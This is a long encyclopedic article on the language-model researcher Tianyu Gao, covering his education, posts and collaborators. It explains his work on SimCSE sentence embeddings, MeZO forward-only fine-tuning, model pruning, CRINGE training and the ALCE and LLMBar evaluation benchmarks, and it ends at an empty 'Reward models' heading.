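# Tianyu Gao: career and language model research

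## Education, posts and collaborators

Tianyu Gao is a computer scientist who studies language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Princeton. His best-known paper is SimCSE (2021), which presents a method for turning a sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. He has also worked on training language models with fewer computing resources, on how to test them, and on models that can process hundreds of pages at a time. Nearly all of this is joint work, most of it with his doctoral adviser, Danqi Chen, and other members of her group.

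Several terms recur in that work. A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can then answer questions or follow instructions. It processes and produces text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training* is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of general text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) after each batch of predictions. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. The model can't use text outside the window unless training has left some trace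 of it in the parameters.

### Relation extraction at Tsinghua

Gao joined Tsinghua University's language processing laboratory, THUNLP, in January 2018 under Professor Zhiyuan Liu. He was then near the end of a year-long internship on semantic segmentation, the task of labeling each pixel of an image with what it shows. On a homepage from his third year at Tsinghua, probably late 2018, he listed his interests as natural language processing (the study of programs that handle human language), deep learning, information extraction and knowledge graphs.

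At THUNLP he worked on relation extraction, which turns facts stated in text into entries a database can store. Given the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the two names in it, a program has to pick the relation between them from a fixed list, such as place of birth, employer or spouse. The output is a triple: Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw. A large collection of such triples makes up a knowledge graph, which a search engine can query directly. The task is hard because the same fact can be worded differently, as in "Warsaw-born Marie Curie", and because the same two names can appear in a sentence that isn't about her birth, such as "Marie Curie left Warsaw in 1891."

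Training a program to recognize a relation normally takes many labeled sentences, which are unavailable for most relations. In few-shot relation classification, the program gets only a handful. A typical test provides one or five example sentences for each of five relations that were absent from the program's training, and the program has to assign a new sentence to one of the five. A standard method, the prototypical network, converts each example into a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors for each relation into a "prototype", and chooses the relation whose prototype is nearest to the new sentence's vector. A single mislabeled sentence can distort this average, because with five examples per relation it contributes a fifth of the prototype.

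Gao and Xu Han, the equal first authors, addressed that problem with Liu and Maosong Sun in *Hybrid Attention-Based Prototypical Networks for Noisy Few-Shot Relation Classification*, a paper for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They replaced the plain average with one that gives more weight to examples resembling the new sentence, which reduces the effect of stray examples. They also weighted the individual numbers in the vectors, so that the features that best distinguish the relations count most when measuring distance. On his homepage, Gao reported a "great improvement" over baseline models in accuracy and in how fast training converged, but gave no figures.

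He also helped write OpenNRE, an open-source package that puts several neural methods for relation extraction into one framework, so that a researcher can change one component, such as the sentence encoder, without changing the rest. Han, Gao and colleagues published a paper on it in 2019. Gao helped with the toolkit and several baseline models for FewRel, a large data set for few-shot relation extraction. He was then first author of its successor, FewRel 2.0 (2019), which made the test harder by taking the test sentences from biomedical writing, while the training sentences come from Wikipedia, and by allowing "none of the above" as a correct answer. The best few-shot models of the time struggled with both changes.

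### Princeton, the thesis and the honors

Gao finished his BEng in 2020 and started at Princeton the same year. Chen, also a Tsinghua graduate, is an associate professor of computer science there and co-leads the Princeton NLP Group. Gao continued to work on learning from few examples, and one of his first papers with Chen was *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2021). Unlike his earlier work on the subject, it started from a general model already trained on a large amount of text.

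Chen's publication list on Princeton University's website includes eighteen papers that Gao co-wrote, dated 2021 to 2025. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Gao is first author on six of the papers, second on seven, and last on one, *LitSearch* (2024), a benchmark for programs that search the scientific literature. So other people led most of these papers, including several that readers most often associate with him.

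His 2025 thesis shares its title with a talk he gave at several universities that year. *Enabling Language Models to Process Information at Scale* (Gao, 2025) begins by contrasting the use of knowledge stored during pre-training with the ability to gather, combine and reason over a large amount of new material on the spot. Stored knowledge is enough for remarkable scores on exam-style benchmarks, but a research assistant or a search engine that writes its own answers would need the second ability. In the talk, Gao presents most of his Princeton work as a contribution to that ability. He devised a test of whether models give citations that let a reader verify their answers. Models were unreliable with long inputs, such as dozens of web pages, so he built models with longer context windows. His work on embeddings helps find the right documents for a model to read, and his work on cheaper pre-training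 and customization makes such systems practical to deploy.

A few of the papers don't fit neatly into this account of five years of research. One from 2022 is about recovering private text from federated learning, a way of training a model across many devices without pooling their data. The abstract also describes his long-context models as better than "leading industry efforts" for a small fraction of the computing budget, but this compares them with the models of 2024, not current ones.

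The biography that accompanied the talk at the University of Chicago, which Gao gave in April 2025, has three honors from the Princeton years:

- an outstanding paper award at ACL 2022, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics;
- an IBM PhD Fellowship in 2023;
- leadership of the first workshop on long-context foundation models, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, language models among them.

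The biography for Gao's talk at the University of California, Irvine, a month earlier had the same wording, so it hardly counts as a second source. *Lab*, the membership page of Chen's research group, is separate evidence of the IBM money, since Chen thanks IBM there for funding Gao.

The prize-winning paper was almost certainly *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2022), which re-examines how researchers score systems that answer questions in conversation. Huihan Li, then a master's student at Princeton, was its first author and Gao its second. Neither biography names the paper, but this is the only ACL 2022 paper that Gao wrote with Chen. This identification would be wrong only if Gao had another paper at the conference without Chen.

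### Posts since the doctorate

Gao was still a fifth-year doctoral student when he spoke in Chicago on April 29, 2025. By October 9, when he gave the talk at Stanford, he was at OpenAI and was due to become an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). As of September 2026, Chen's page lists him at "Meta TBD", meaning TBD Lab, a group at Meta that develops the company's large models, and still as an "incoming" assistant professor at UCSD. Neither source gives a date or reason for his move to Meta. Chen's page includes students who graduated in 2026, so it had been updated fairly recently, though some entries may be out of date. It also lists two other former members of her group at Meta TBD, Yong Lin and Zexuan Zhong. Zhong wrote two papers with Gao.

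Gao had probably not started in San Diego by then. He is not among the six arrivals for fall 2025 in the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *New faculty join the Jacobs School* (2025). As of March 2026, the only Gao in the school's *Faculty Profiles* was Sicun Gao, an associate professor who works on automated reasoning. Tianyu Gao was also missing from the UCSD NLP Group's *People* in December 2025. This is weaker evidence because parts of that page still invited applications for the 2023–24 admissions cycle, although it already included Dan Fu, who was due to start the following month. These sources make a start before March 2026 unlikely, but they all predate the 2026–27 academic year and don't rule out a later start. For the months after March 2026, the best evidence is the word "incoming" on Chen's page.

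### Collaborators

The table lists the four co-authors, besides Chen, who were most important to Gao's best-known papers, along with their careers and their work with him. Among the projects it names, Sheared LLaMA is a pair of small models cut down from a larger one, LLMBar is a test for language models that grade other models' answers, ProLong is a family of long-context models, and HELMET and LongProc are benchmarks for long-context models.

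| Collaborator | Joint papers with Gao | At Princeton | Position, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Wettig | How much text to hide from a model in pre-training (2023); ProLong, metadata in pre-training, and the memory needs of long-context models (2025) | PhD 2026 | Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools |
| Howard Yen | Answers with citations (2023); reading long texts in parallel pieces (2024); HELMET, ProLong and LongProc (2025) | Undergraduate and master's student 2021–2024, then PhD student | PhD student, on leave at Anthropic |
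| Mengzhou Xia | Sheared LLaMA and LitSearch (2024) | PhD 2025 | OpenAI; incoming assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Zhiyuan Zeng | LLMBar and Sheared LLaMA (2024) | Visiting undergraduate, summer 2023 | Went on to a PhD at the University of Washington |

Yen has written five papers with Gao, the most of the four. Gao was first author of the 2023 paper on citations, which appeared while Yen was still an undergraduate or master's student. Yen was first author and Gao second on the 2024 paper and on HELMET. Gao was again first author on ProLong, followed by Wettig and Yen.

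Wettig specializes in the choice of training data, the subject of his thesis, *Building Better Language Models with Data Curation*. The paper on metadata, with Gao as first author and Wettig as second, is on a closely related subject. Xia wrote her thesis, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, on getting more out of a given training budget, and led Sheared LLaMA, with Gao as second author. Like Gao, she has since taken a job at an AI company and is due to become a professor. Zeng spent one summer in the group, which led to two papers at the same 2024 conference. He was first author of one of them, LLMBar. Chen's page lists only Zeng's next step after Princeton, so his present position may be different.

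Co-authors help distinguish Gao's papers from those of namesakes in neighboring fields. One namesake, who also goes by Peter, is a master's student in electrical and computer engineering at Johns Hopkins University and works on speech and language processing. A paper written with Chen, Wettig or Yen is very probably by the Princeton graduate, as is a relation extraction paper from around 2019 written with Zhiyuan Liu.

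## Training methods: sentence embeddings, low-memory fine-tuning and smaller models

### SimCSE

The relation classifiers that Gao worked on at Tsinghua compare sentences by the distance between their vectors, so their accuracy depends on the quality of those vectors. SimCSE is a method for producing better vectors for sentences of any kind. Such vectors are called *sentence embeddings*, and good ones are similar for sentences with similar meanings. A search engine can compute vectors for its documents in advance, compute one for each query as it arrives, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

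BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn any sentence into a vector, but these vectors are poorly suited to comparing sentences. They occupy a narrow cone in the space of possible vectors, so even unrelated sentences get similar ones. *Contrastive learning* can fix this by training a network on pairs, so that matching items get similar vectors and other items get dissimilar ones. Researchers can make a matching pair of images by cropping or rotating a picture, but matching sentences are harder to make because even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can change the meaning.

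*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) makes matching pairs by running the same sentence through the network twice, without editing the text. The two resulting vectors differ slightly because of *dropout*, a standard part of training. Dropout sets a new random selection of the network's internal values, normally 10%, to zero on each run so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The other sentences in the same training batch serve as the non-matching items. Gao and Xingcheng Yao, who was then at Tsinghua, are equal first authors.

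For sentence *i* in a batch of *N* sentences, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j')/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the sentence's vectors from the first and second pass. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the correct match's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

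The table below gives a worked example for a batch of three sentences, using invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1. A is "A man plays the guitar", B is "A woman plays the violin" and C is "Shares fell on Monday."

| First pass | Similarity to A, second pass | Similarity to B, second pass | Similarity to C, second pass | Share of correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.049 |
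| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.952 | 0.049 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

For A, the three terms are $e^9 = 8103$, $e^6 = 403$ and $e^1 = 2.7$. The share is 8103/8509, or 0.952, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.049. The average loss for the batch is 0.033. If the similarity between A and B were 0.8 instead of 0.6, A's loss would jump to 0.31, so the training pushes hardest to separate the most similar sentences, even when they really are related, as A and B are. This probably did little harm in SimCSE, because Gao and colleagues trained on a million sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia, few of which would have resembled each other.

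A supervised version of SimCSE uses labeled data from natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a sentence. To create this data, people read a sentence and wrote one that must be true if the first is (an entailment) and one that must be false (a contradiction). Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", they might write "A man is performing music" and "The man is asleep." SimCSE treats the entailment as the matching sentence and adds the contradictions to the bottom of the fraction as further items to push away. Contradictions are useful because they often share a subject and vocabulary with the original, so they are harder to tell apart from a true match than random sentences are. Adding them raised the score on one benchmark's development set from 84.9 to 86.2.

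The next table gives average scores on seven tests of sentence similarity. A score of 100 would mean that the embeddings rank sentence pairs by similarity in the same order as human raters do.

| Method | Labeled training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged vectors | No | 56.70 |
| GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word | No | 61.32 |
| Contrastive tension, the best earlier result | No | 72.05 |
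| SimCSE | No | 76.25 |
| Sentence-BERT | Yes | 74.89 |
| Sentence-BERT with contrastive tension, the best earlier result | Yes | 79.39 |
| SimCSE | Yes | 81.57 |

When trained without labels, SimCSE beat Sentence-BERT, a widely used method that needs them. All the SimCSE scores in the table are for the base version of BERT. The supervised version reached 83.76 with RoBERTa-large, a larger and better-trained network.

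Unsupervised SimCSE depends on dropout. On the development set of the STS-B benchmark, it scored 82.5 with the usual 10% dropout and 71.1 with none. When Gao and colleagues kept the dropout but zeroed the same values in both passes, the score fell to 43.6. In both of these versions the two vectors of a pair are identical, so their similarity is 1 from the start and the loss can only push different sentences apart. The vectors still spread out from BERT's narrow cone, but nothing keeps sentences with similar meanings close together. This explains why both versions did badly, but not why identical dropout did so much worse than no dropout. Editing the text also worked less well than dropout alone. Deleting one word gave a score of 75.9, and swapping a word for a synonym gave 77.4.

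*Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) credits Sentence-BERT and SimCSE with making contrastive learning the dominant approach to sentence embeddings. Developers still use a contrastive loss, but they now start from much larger models built to generate text. *Gemini Embedding* (2025), for example, starts from Google's Gemini. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 billion for the base version of BERT. They trained first on about 150 million pairs of texts written by a language model, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Their contrastive loss ignores any supposedly non-matching text that looks clearly more similar than the true match, which helps avoid pushing related texts apart. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends these models to images,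 with slightly lower scores on text.

Embedding models trained without labeled pairs now score well below those trained with them. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) has the best result without labeled pairs on the English part of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, at 61.9. The largest model from Zhang and colleagues scored 75.2 on the same tests, or 68.7 when every type of task counts equally.

General language models can also do these tasks with no embedding training. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten of them with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6 and the best embedding model 77.2, a difference within statistical noise. But one run through the tasks cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with the embedding model. Gemini was clearly better at retrieval, so it might make sense to use embeddings to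 find a shortlist and a general model to rank it.

### MeZO: fine-tuning without a backward pass

BERT is small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics processor (GPU). With models a hundred times larger, memory becomes the obstacle. Ordinary fine-tuning begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes some examples and the computer calculates the loss, a measure of the model's errors. A backward pass, or backpropagation, then calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, known as the gradient. The computer must store the intermediate results of the forward pass, the gradient for every parameter and, with the popular optimizer Adam, running averages based on past gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning this way took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model.

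Their alternative, MeZO, uses only forward passes. Sadhika Malladi and Gao are equal first authors. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a random seed, and use it to generate *z*, a list of random numbers with one for every parameter.
2. Add $\epsilon z$ to the parameters, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Run the model on a batch of examples and record the loss, $L_+$.
3. Subtract $2\epsilon z$, so that the parameters are now on the other side of their starting point. Run the model again and record the loss, $L_-$.
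4. Restore the parameters and estimate the slope in the direction of *z*: $g = (L_+ - L_-)/2\epsilon$.
5. Subtract $\eta g z$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In a hypothetical example where $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.003 and 1.997, the slope is 0.006/0.002, or 3. The loss rises in the direction of *z*, so the step goes the opposite way.

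Estimating a slope from two measurements is an old idea, but *z* is as large as the model itself, so storing it would double the memory. MeZO stores only the seed. A random number generator that starts from the same seed gives the same numbers, so the program can regenerate each part of *z* as needed. The initial seed and the list of slopes are also enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original. For a model with 66 billion parameters, that record takes up less than 0.1 megabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for the equivalent file from LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added parameters.

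On one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, MeZO could fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters, while the limit with backpropagation and Adam was 2.7 billion. MeZO's accuracy was often close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. On OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, the basic version of MeZO was better than ordinary fine-tuning or within one percentage point of it on 6 of 11 tasks. Taking the best of three MeZO variants for each task raises the count to 7. Some of the other gaps were large. On CB, a small test of what a passage implies, the best variant scored 69.6 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9.

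MeZO takes many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning, 20,000 compared with 625 on OPT-13B, but each step is faster and needs fewer GPUs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Malladi and colleagues used half as many GPU-hours with MeZO, but they caution that this depends heavily on the implementation. Their comparison also leaves out other ways of saving memory, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, so the twelvefold memory saving is relative to a standard setup, not the most memory-efficient one.

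MeZO can train models with billions of parameters, although classical theory suggests that this kind of training should slow down in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make it hopeless at that size. Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown can depend instead on the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably, which may be small in a model that has already had a lot of training. They had to assume that it is small because measuring it in a large model would take too much computation. In experiments, MeZO worked only with prompts, which fits this explanation because prompts phrase a task as text to complete and so make it resemble pre-training.

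Later research has reduced the number of steps. *FZOO* (2025) describes a method that needs a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average and is 3% more accurate.

### Smaller models and better use of data

MeZO saves memory when adapting a finished model. Two other papers are about the computation needed to make the model in the first place. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, down to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. They took the target dimensions from existing small models that run efficiently, then used training to learn which layers and other components to keep. Pruning damages a model, so most of the work went into a second stage, in which they continued pre-training on 50 billion tokens. The pruned model had kept more of its knowledge of computer code than of general web text, so the program adjusted the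 mix of data during training to favor whatever lagged furthest behind. One web collection, C4, went from 15% of the data to 49%. The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on 11 tasks, compared with 64.6 for the original LLaMA2-7B and 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size that other developers had trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues estimated that they used about 3% as much computation as OpenLLaMA required. This leaves out the computation used to train LLaMA2-7B, so the saving applies only to someone who already has a good large model to cut down.

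In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on documents labelled with their source. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" precedes each text. The last 10% uses plain text so that the model also works without the labels; when they skipped this stage, the average score dropped by more than five points. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tasks. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so the method saved a third of the data. With 160 billion tokens the standard model scored 55.7, and half of that one-point gap comes from one task, OpenBookQA. Gao and colleagues had the resources to run each experiment only once, but they saw gains at four model sizes and on three data sets, which makes chance a less likely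 explanation. Random strings worked just as well as web addresses, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together, not from what the addresses mean. Training with metadata may, however, make models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt; *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds this effect in experiments with artificial languages.

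### CRINGE and preference training

*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a model on examples of what it should not write, such as insults or replies that users marked with a thumbs-down. Developers often have such examples, but pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning treat every training text as something to imitate. Gao, the second author, was affiliated with both Meta AI and Princeton, and the other authors were at Meta.

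An earlier method, unlikelihood training, simply lowers the probability of each token in a bad reply. But that probability has to go somewhere, and it may go to rare or nonsensical tokens. CRINGE gives it a better destination. For each token in the bad reply, the program looks at the model's own top predictions for that position, leaves out the bad token, and picks one of the others at random, favoring the likelier ones. The loss then compares the model's scores for the two tokens:

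$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alternative}}}\right)$$

If the bad token scores 4 and the alternative scores 3 (invented numbers), the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the bad token's score to 1, the loss falls to 0.13. This is contrastive learning applied to single tokens instead of whole sentences. The model still trains on good replies in the ordinary way, and a weight sets how much the bad replies count.

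The method can also be used in rounds. After the first, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged data set. In a test with toxic prompts, the share of safe replies rose from 59.4% for the original chatbot to 94.5% after one round and 99.9% with further training. Unlikelihood training reached 86.7%. The same classifier scored this test and labeled the training data, which would tend to raise the repeated version's score, so Adolphs and colleagues checked the results with an unrelated toxicity detector. CRINGE still did well. Safe replies aren't always good ones, however. The model answered one obscene prompt with "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

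CRINGE depends on the model already being good enough to suggest sensible alternatives. It also needs each reply labelled good or bad, whereas most later preference training uses pairs of replies and a record of which one people preferred. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), a group that did not include Gao, adapted the method to pairs in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark where a language model compares replies with those of an older OpenAI model, their version won 54.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the original CRINGE and 50.2% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on pairs. Their version had an extra round of training, which accounted for most of its lead over DPO, since DPO reached 53.6% when it had one too.

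*SimPO* (2024), a well-known preference method from the same Princeton group, is by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, not Gao.

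## Testing how language models are evaluated

The AlpacaFarm win rates quoted above come from one language model grading other models' replies. Automatic scoring like this is fast and cheap, but it is useful only if it agrees with a careful person's judgment. Gao has co-written three papers that test this agreement. They cover systems that answer questions in conversation, answers with citations, and language models that grade other models.

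### Live conversations instead of recordings

In conversational question answering, a person asks a series of questions about a passage that only the system can see. Later questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, "When did she join the band?" may lead to "Why did she leave?" The usual test replays a recorded conversation between two people. Before each question, the system receives the earlier questions with the correct human answers, which it would never have in real use, even if its own answers were wrong.

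In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) had people talk to four systems directly. Huihan Li and Gao contributed equally to the paper, which probably won the ACL 2022 award. Each questioner asked 8 to 12 questions about a passage from QuAC, a standard data set, then read the passage and marked the answers. The questioners tended to accept any answer of the right type, such as any date in reply to "When was it?", so two more people checked each conversation and the majority decided. The study covered 100 passages, 1,446 conversations and 15,059 questions.

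| System | Recorded conversations: overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Live conversations: correct answers (%) | Live, answerable questions only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (a simple system built on that model) | 63.2 | 82.6 | 75.9 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

The recorded and live scores use different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. GraphFlow beat BERT on the recordings but lost to it in live conversation, and ExCorD's lead over HAM almost disappeared. GraphFlow's problem was recognizing questions that the passage doesn't answer. It identified 72.5% of them, compared with 95.2% for BERT. These questions made up about a third of the live conversations with the other three systems, but only a fifth of the recordings. People who get poor answers have less to follow up on, so they ask more questions that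 the passage doesn't answer.

One remedy is to replay the recorded questions but give the system its own earlier answers, though some questions then stop making sense. In one recorded conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song, which was "Punch in the Face", and then asks, "How did it fare?" If the system couldn't answer the first question, "it" has nothing to refer to. In 100 conversations with ExCorD, 23% of the questions became invalid for this or a similar reason.

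Li and colleagues therefore added a program that works out what each pronoun refers to, first with the correct answers as the history and then with the system's own. If the results differ, the program replaces the pronoun with the name, as in "How did Punch in the Face fare?" The automatic test then ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did, but it also did so without rewriting when the history contained the systems' own answers. For most pairs of systems, rewriting brought the test closer to human judgment on individual passages, although the test and the judges still agreed on the better system for fewer than 70% of passages.

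### Scoring citations

A QuAC answer comes from a single known passage. A chatbot that searches the web may combine several sources, and a reader can't check its answer without knowing which ones it used. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for such answers. The model receives a question with several 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web, and has to cite passages for each statement it makes. A second model, trained on natural language inference, decides whether the passages support the statement. ALCE has two scores for citations:

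- *Citation recall* is the share of statements whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A statement with no citation scores zero.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores zero if its statement lacks full support. It also scores zero if it can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it.

Here is an invented example:

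| Statement | Cited passages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. | A, on her birth in Warsaw; B, on her two prizes; C, on her husband's childhood | Yes | A, B |
| She studied in Paris. | D, on her studies in Paris | Yes | D |
| She died in 1934. | E, on her laboratory | No | None |

Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Passage A isn't enough alone, but it counts because B and C don't give her birthplace.

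ALCE's citation scores don't measure whether an answer is correct or useful. A system could get an almost perfect citation score by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores correctness and fluency.

The hardest test for long answers was ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 51.1% for ChatGPT and 48.5% for GPT-4 with 20 passages. Both models did better on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with recall of about 73%. When ChatGPT wrote four answers to each ELI5 question and a program kept the one with the highest citation recall, the score rose to 69.3%. This method uses the same measure to choose and grade the answers, so Gao and colleagues also had people check a sample. In that check, recall rose from 50.8% to 59.7%, so about 40% of statements lacked full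 support even in the best system.

The automatic judge's decisions matched people's 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The judge can't detect partial support, which lowers its precision scores.

Later results suggest that the problem persisted in models released after 2023. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports ALCE scores of 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts the two measures to sources that include more than text.

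### LLMBar: judging the judges

ALCE's judge only decides whether a passage supports a sentence. Researchers also give general language models an instruction and two whole responses, and have the model pick the better one. An *LLM evaluator* is a language model together with the prompt that tells it how to judge.

The usual way to test an evaluator is to compare its choices with people's, but people often disagree about which response is better. Two annotators made the same choice 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, another popular benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the labels are a matter of taste. For an instruction to write a yes-or-no question, "Did you have lunch today?" is labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?" in AlpacaFarm's data.

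In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a test with clearer answers, called LLMBar. Gao is the third author. It has 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing collections, with edits where the better response was unclear. In the 319 "adversarial" pairs, the wrong response may look better because it is longer, more detailed or more polished. The team used four methods to make them:

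- *Neighbor* (134 pairs): A program finds a similar instruction in the same data set and uses the response to that one, usually from a stronger model or a person. For a request to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of 4, the right response is "96" and the wrong one explains the general formula.
- *GPTInst* (92 pairs): GPT-4 writes the similar instruction and ChatGPT responds to it. In one pair, the user asks about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" and the wrong response explains "bigger fish to fry".
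- *GPTOut* (47 pairs): GPT-4 directly writes an unhelpful response that resembles a good one.
- *Manual* (46 pairs): The authors devised the pairs themselves. In one, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response is a single sentence about the independence referendum, and the wrong one is a long paragraph about Catalonia that never mentions it.

Zeng and colleagues then removed the easy pairs. ChatGPT judged each pair with four different prompts, seeing the responses in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected mistakes, but a few of the answers are still debatable. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me", the response labeled wrong suggests "Nickname", while the one labeled correct only asks for an interesting fact about the user.

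This filter lowers ChatGPT's score in particular, because it removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT chose correctly on 32.0% of the adversarial pairs, well below chance. LLaMA-2-70B, which had no part in the filtering, scored 32.6%, so the pairs weren't hard only for ChatGPT. They are unusually difficult, so the scores don't show how often an evaluator goes wrong in ordinary use. On the natural pairs, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time with the plain prompt.

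#### Better prompts

The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy with each prompt. Each adversarial score is an average over the four types of pair, and GPT-4 received every pair in both orders.

| Prompt | Adversarial pairs (%) | Natural pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 93.5 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Rules, with reasoning first | 76.6 | 94.5 |
| Rules and questions about the instruction | 82.0 | 93.0 |
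| Rules and GPT-4's own response | 82.6 | 95.5 |
| Rules, questions and own response | 82.8 | 96.0 |

Under the rules, the evaluator should put exact execution of the instruction ahead of qualities such as detail, and mark down responses that contain more or less than the user requested. The rules account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained. The same people wrote the rules and decided which responses were right, so part of the gain may come from telling GPT-4 their standard.

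The other additions give the evaluator a step to complete before it compares the responses. It can write up to three questions specific to the instruction, such as whether a response gives exactly three health tips, or it can write its own response to use as a reference. In a separate test on addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 21.3% with the rules alone to 93.5% with both steps.

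Having GPT-4 reason before it answered lowered its adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%, a surprising result because reasoning first often improves a model's performance. According to Zeng and colleagues, the evaluators' explanations were often even more biased towards the superficially better response. When a model begins by describing the detail and polish of one response, its verdict follows text that already favors that response.

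This finding may not apply to models trained to reason at length. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) switched off this reasoning in two newer models, and both became worse judges. The correlation between GLM-4.6's rankings and the correct ones fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Their benchmark differs from LLMBar, but the type of reasoning also differed, since the LLMBar prompt had requested only a brief explanation.

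#### The human comparison

Zeng and colleagues compare GPT-4's best adversarial score of 82.8% with a human agreement rate of 95%. Two coauthors who hadn't helped curate the pairs measured human agreement by judging a random sample of 80. They agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of the 20 natural ones. With a sample of 60, the true adversarial rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. As coauthors, the judges probably had a similar idea of what counts as following an instruction, so outsiders might agree less often. The 90% rate on natural pairs is even less certain, and GPT-4's best score on natural pairs is higher. The judges were probably better than GPT-4 on the adversarial pairs, but the size of the gap is unclear.

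#### Reward models

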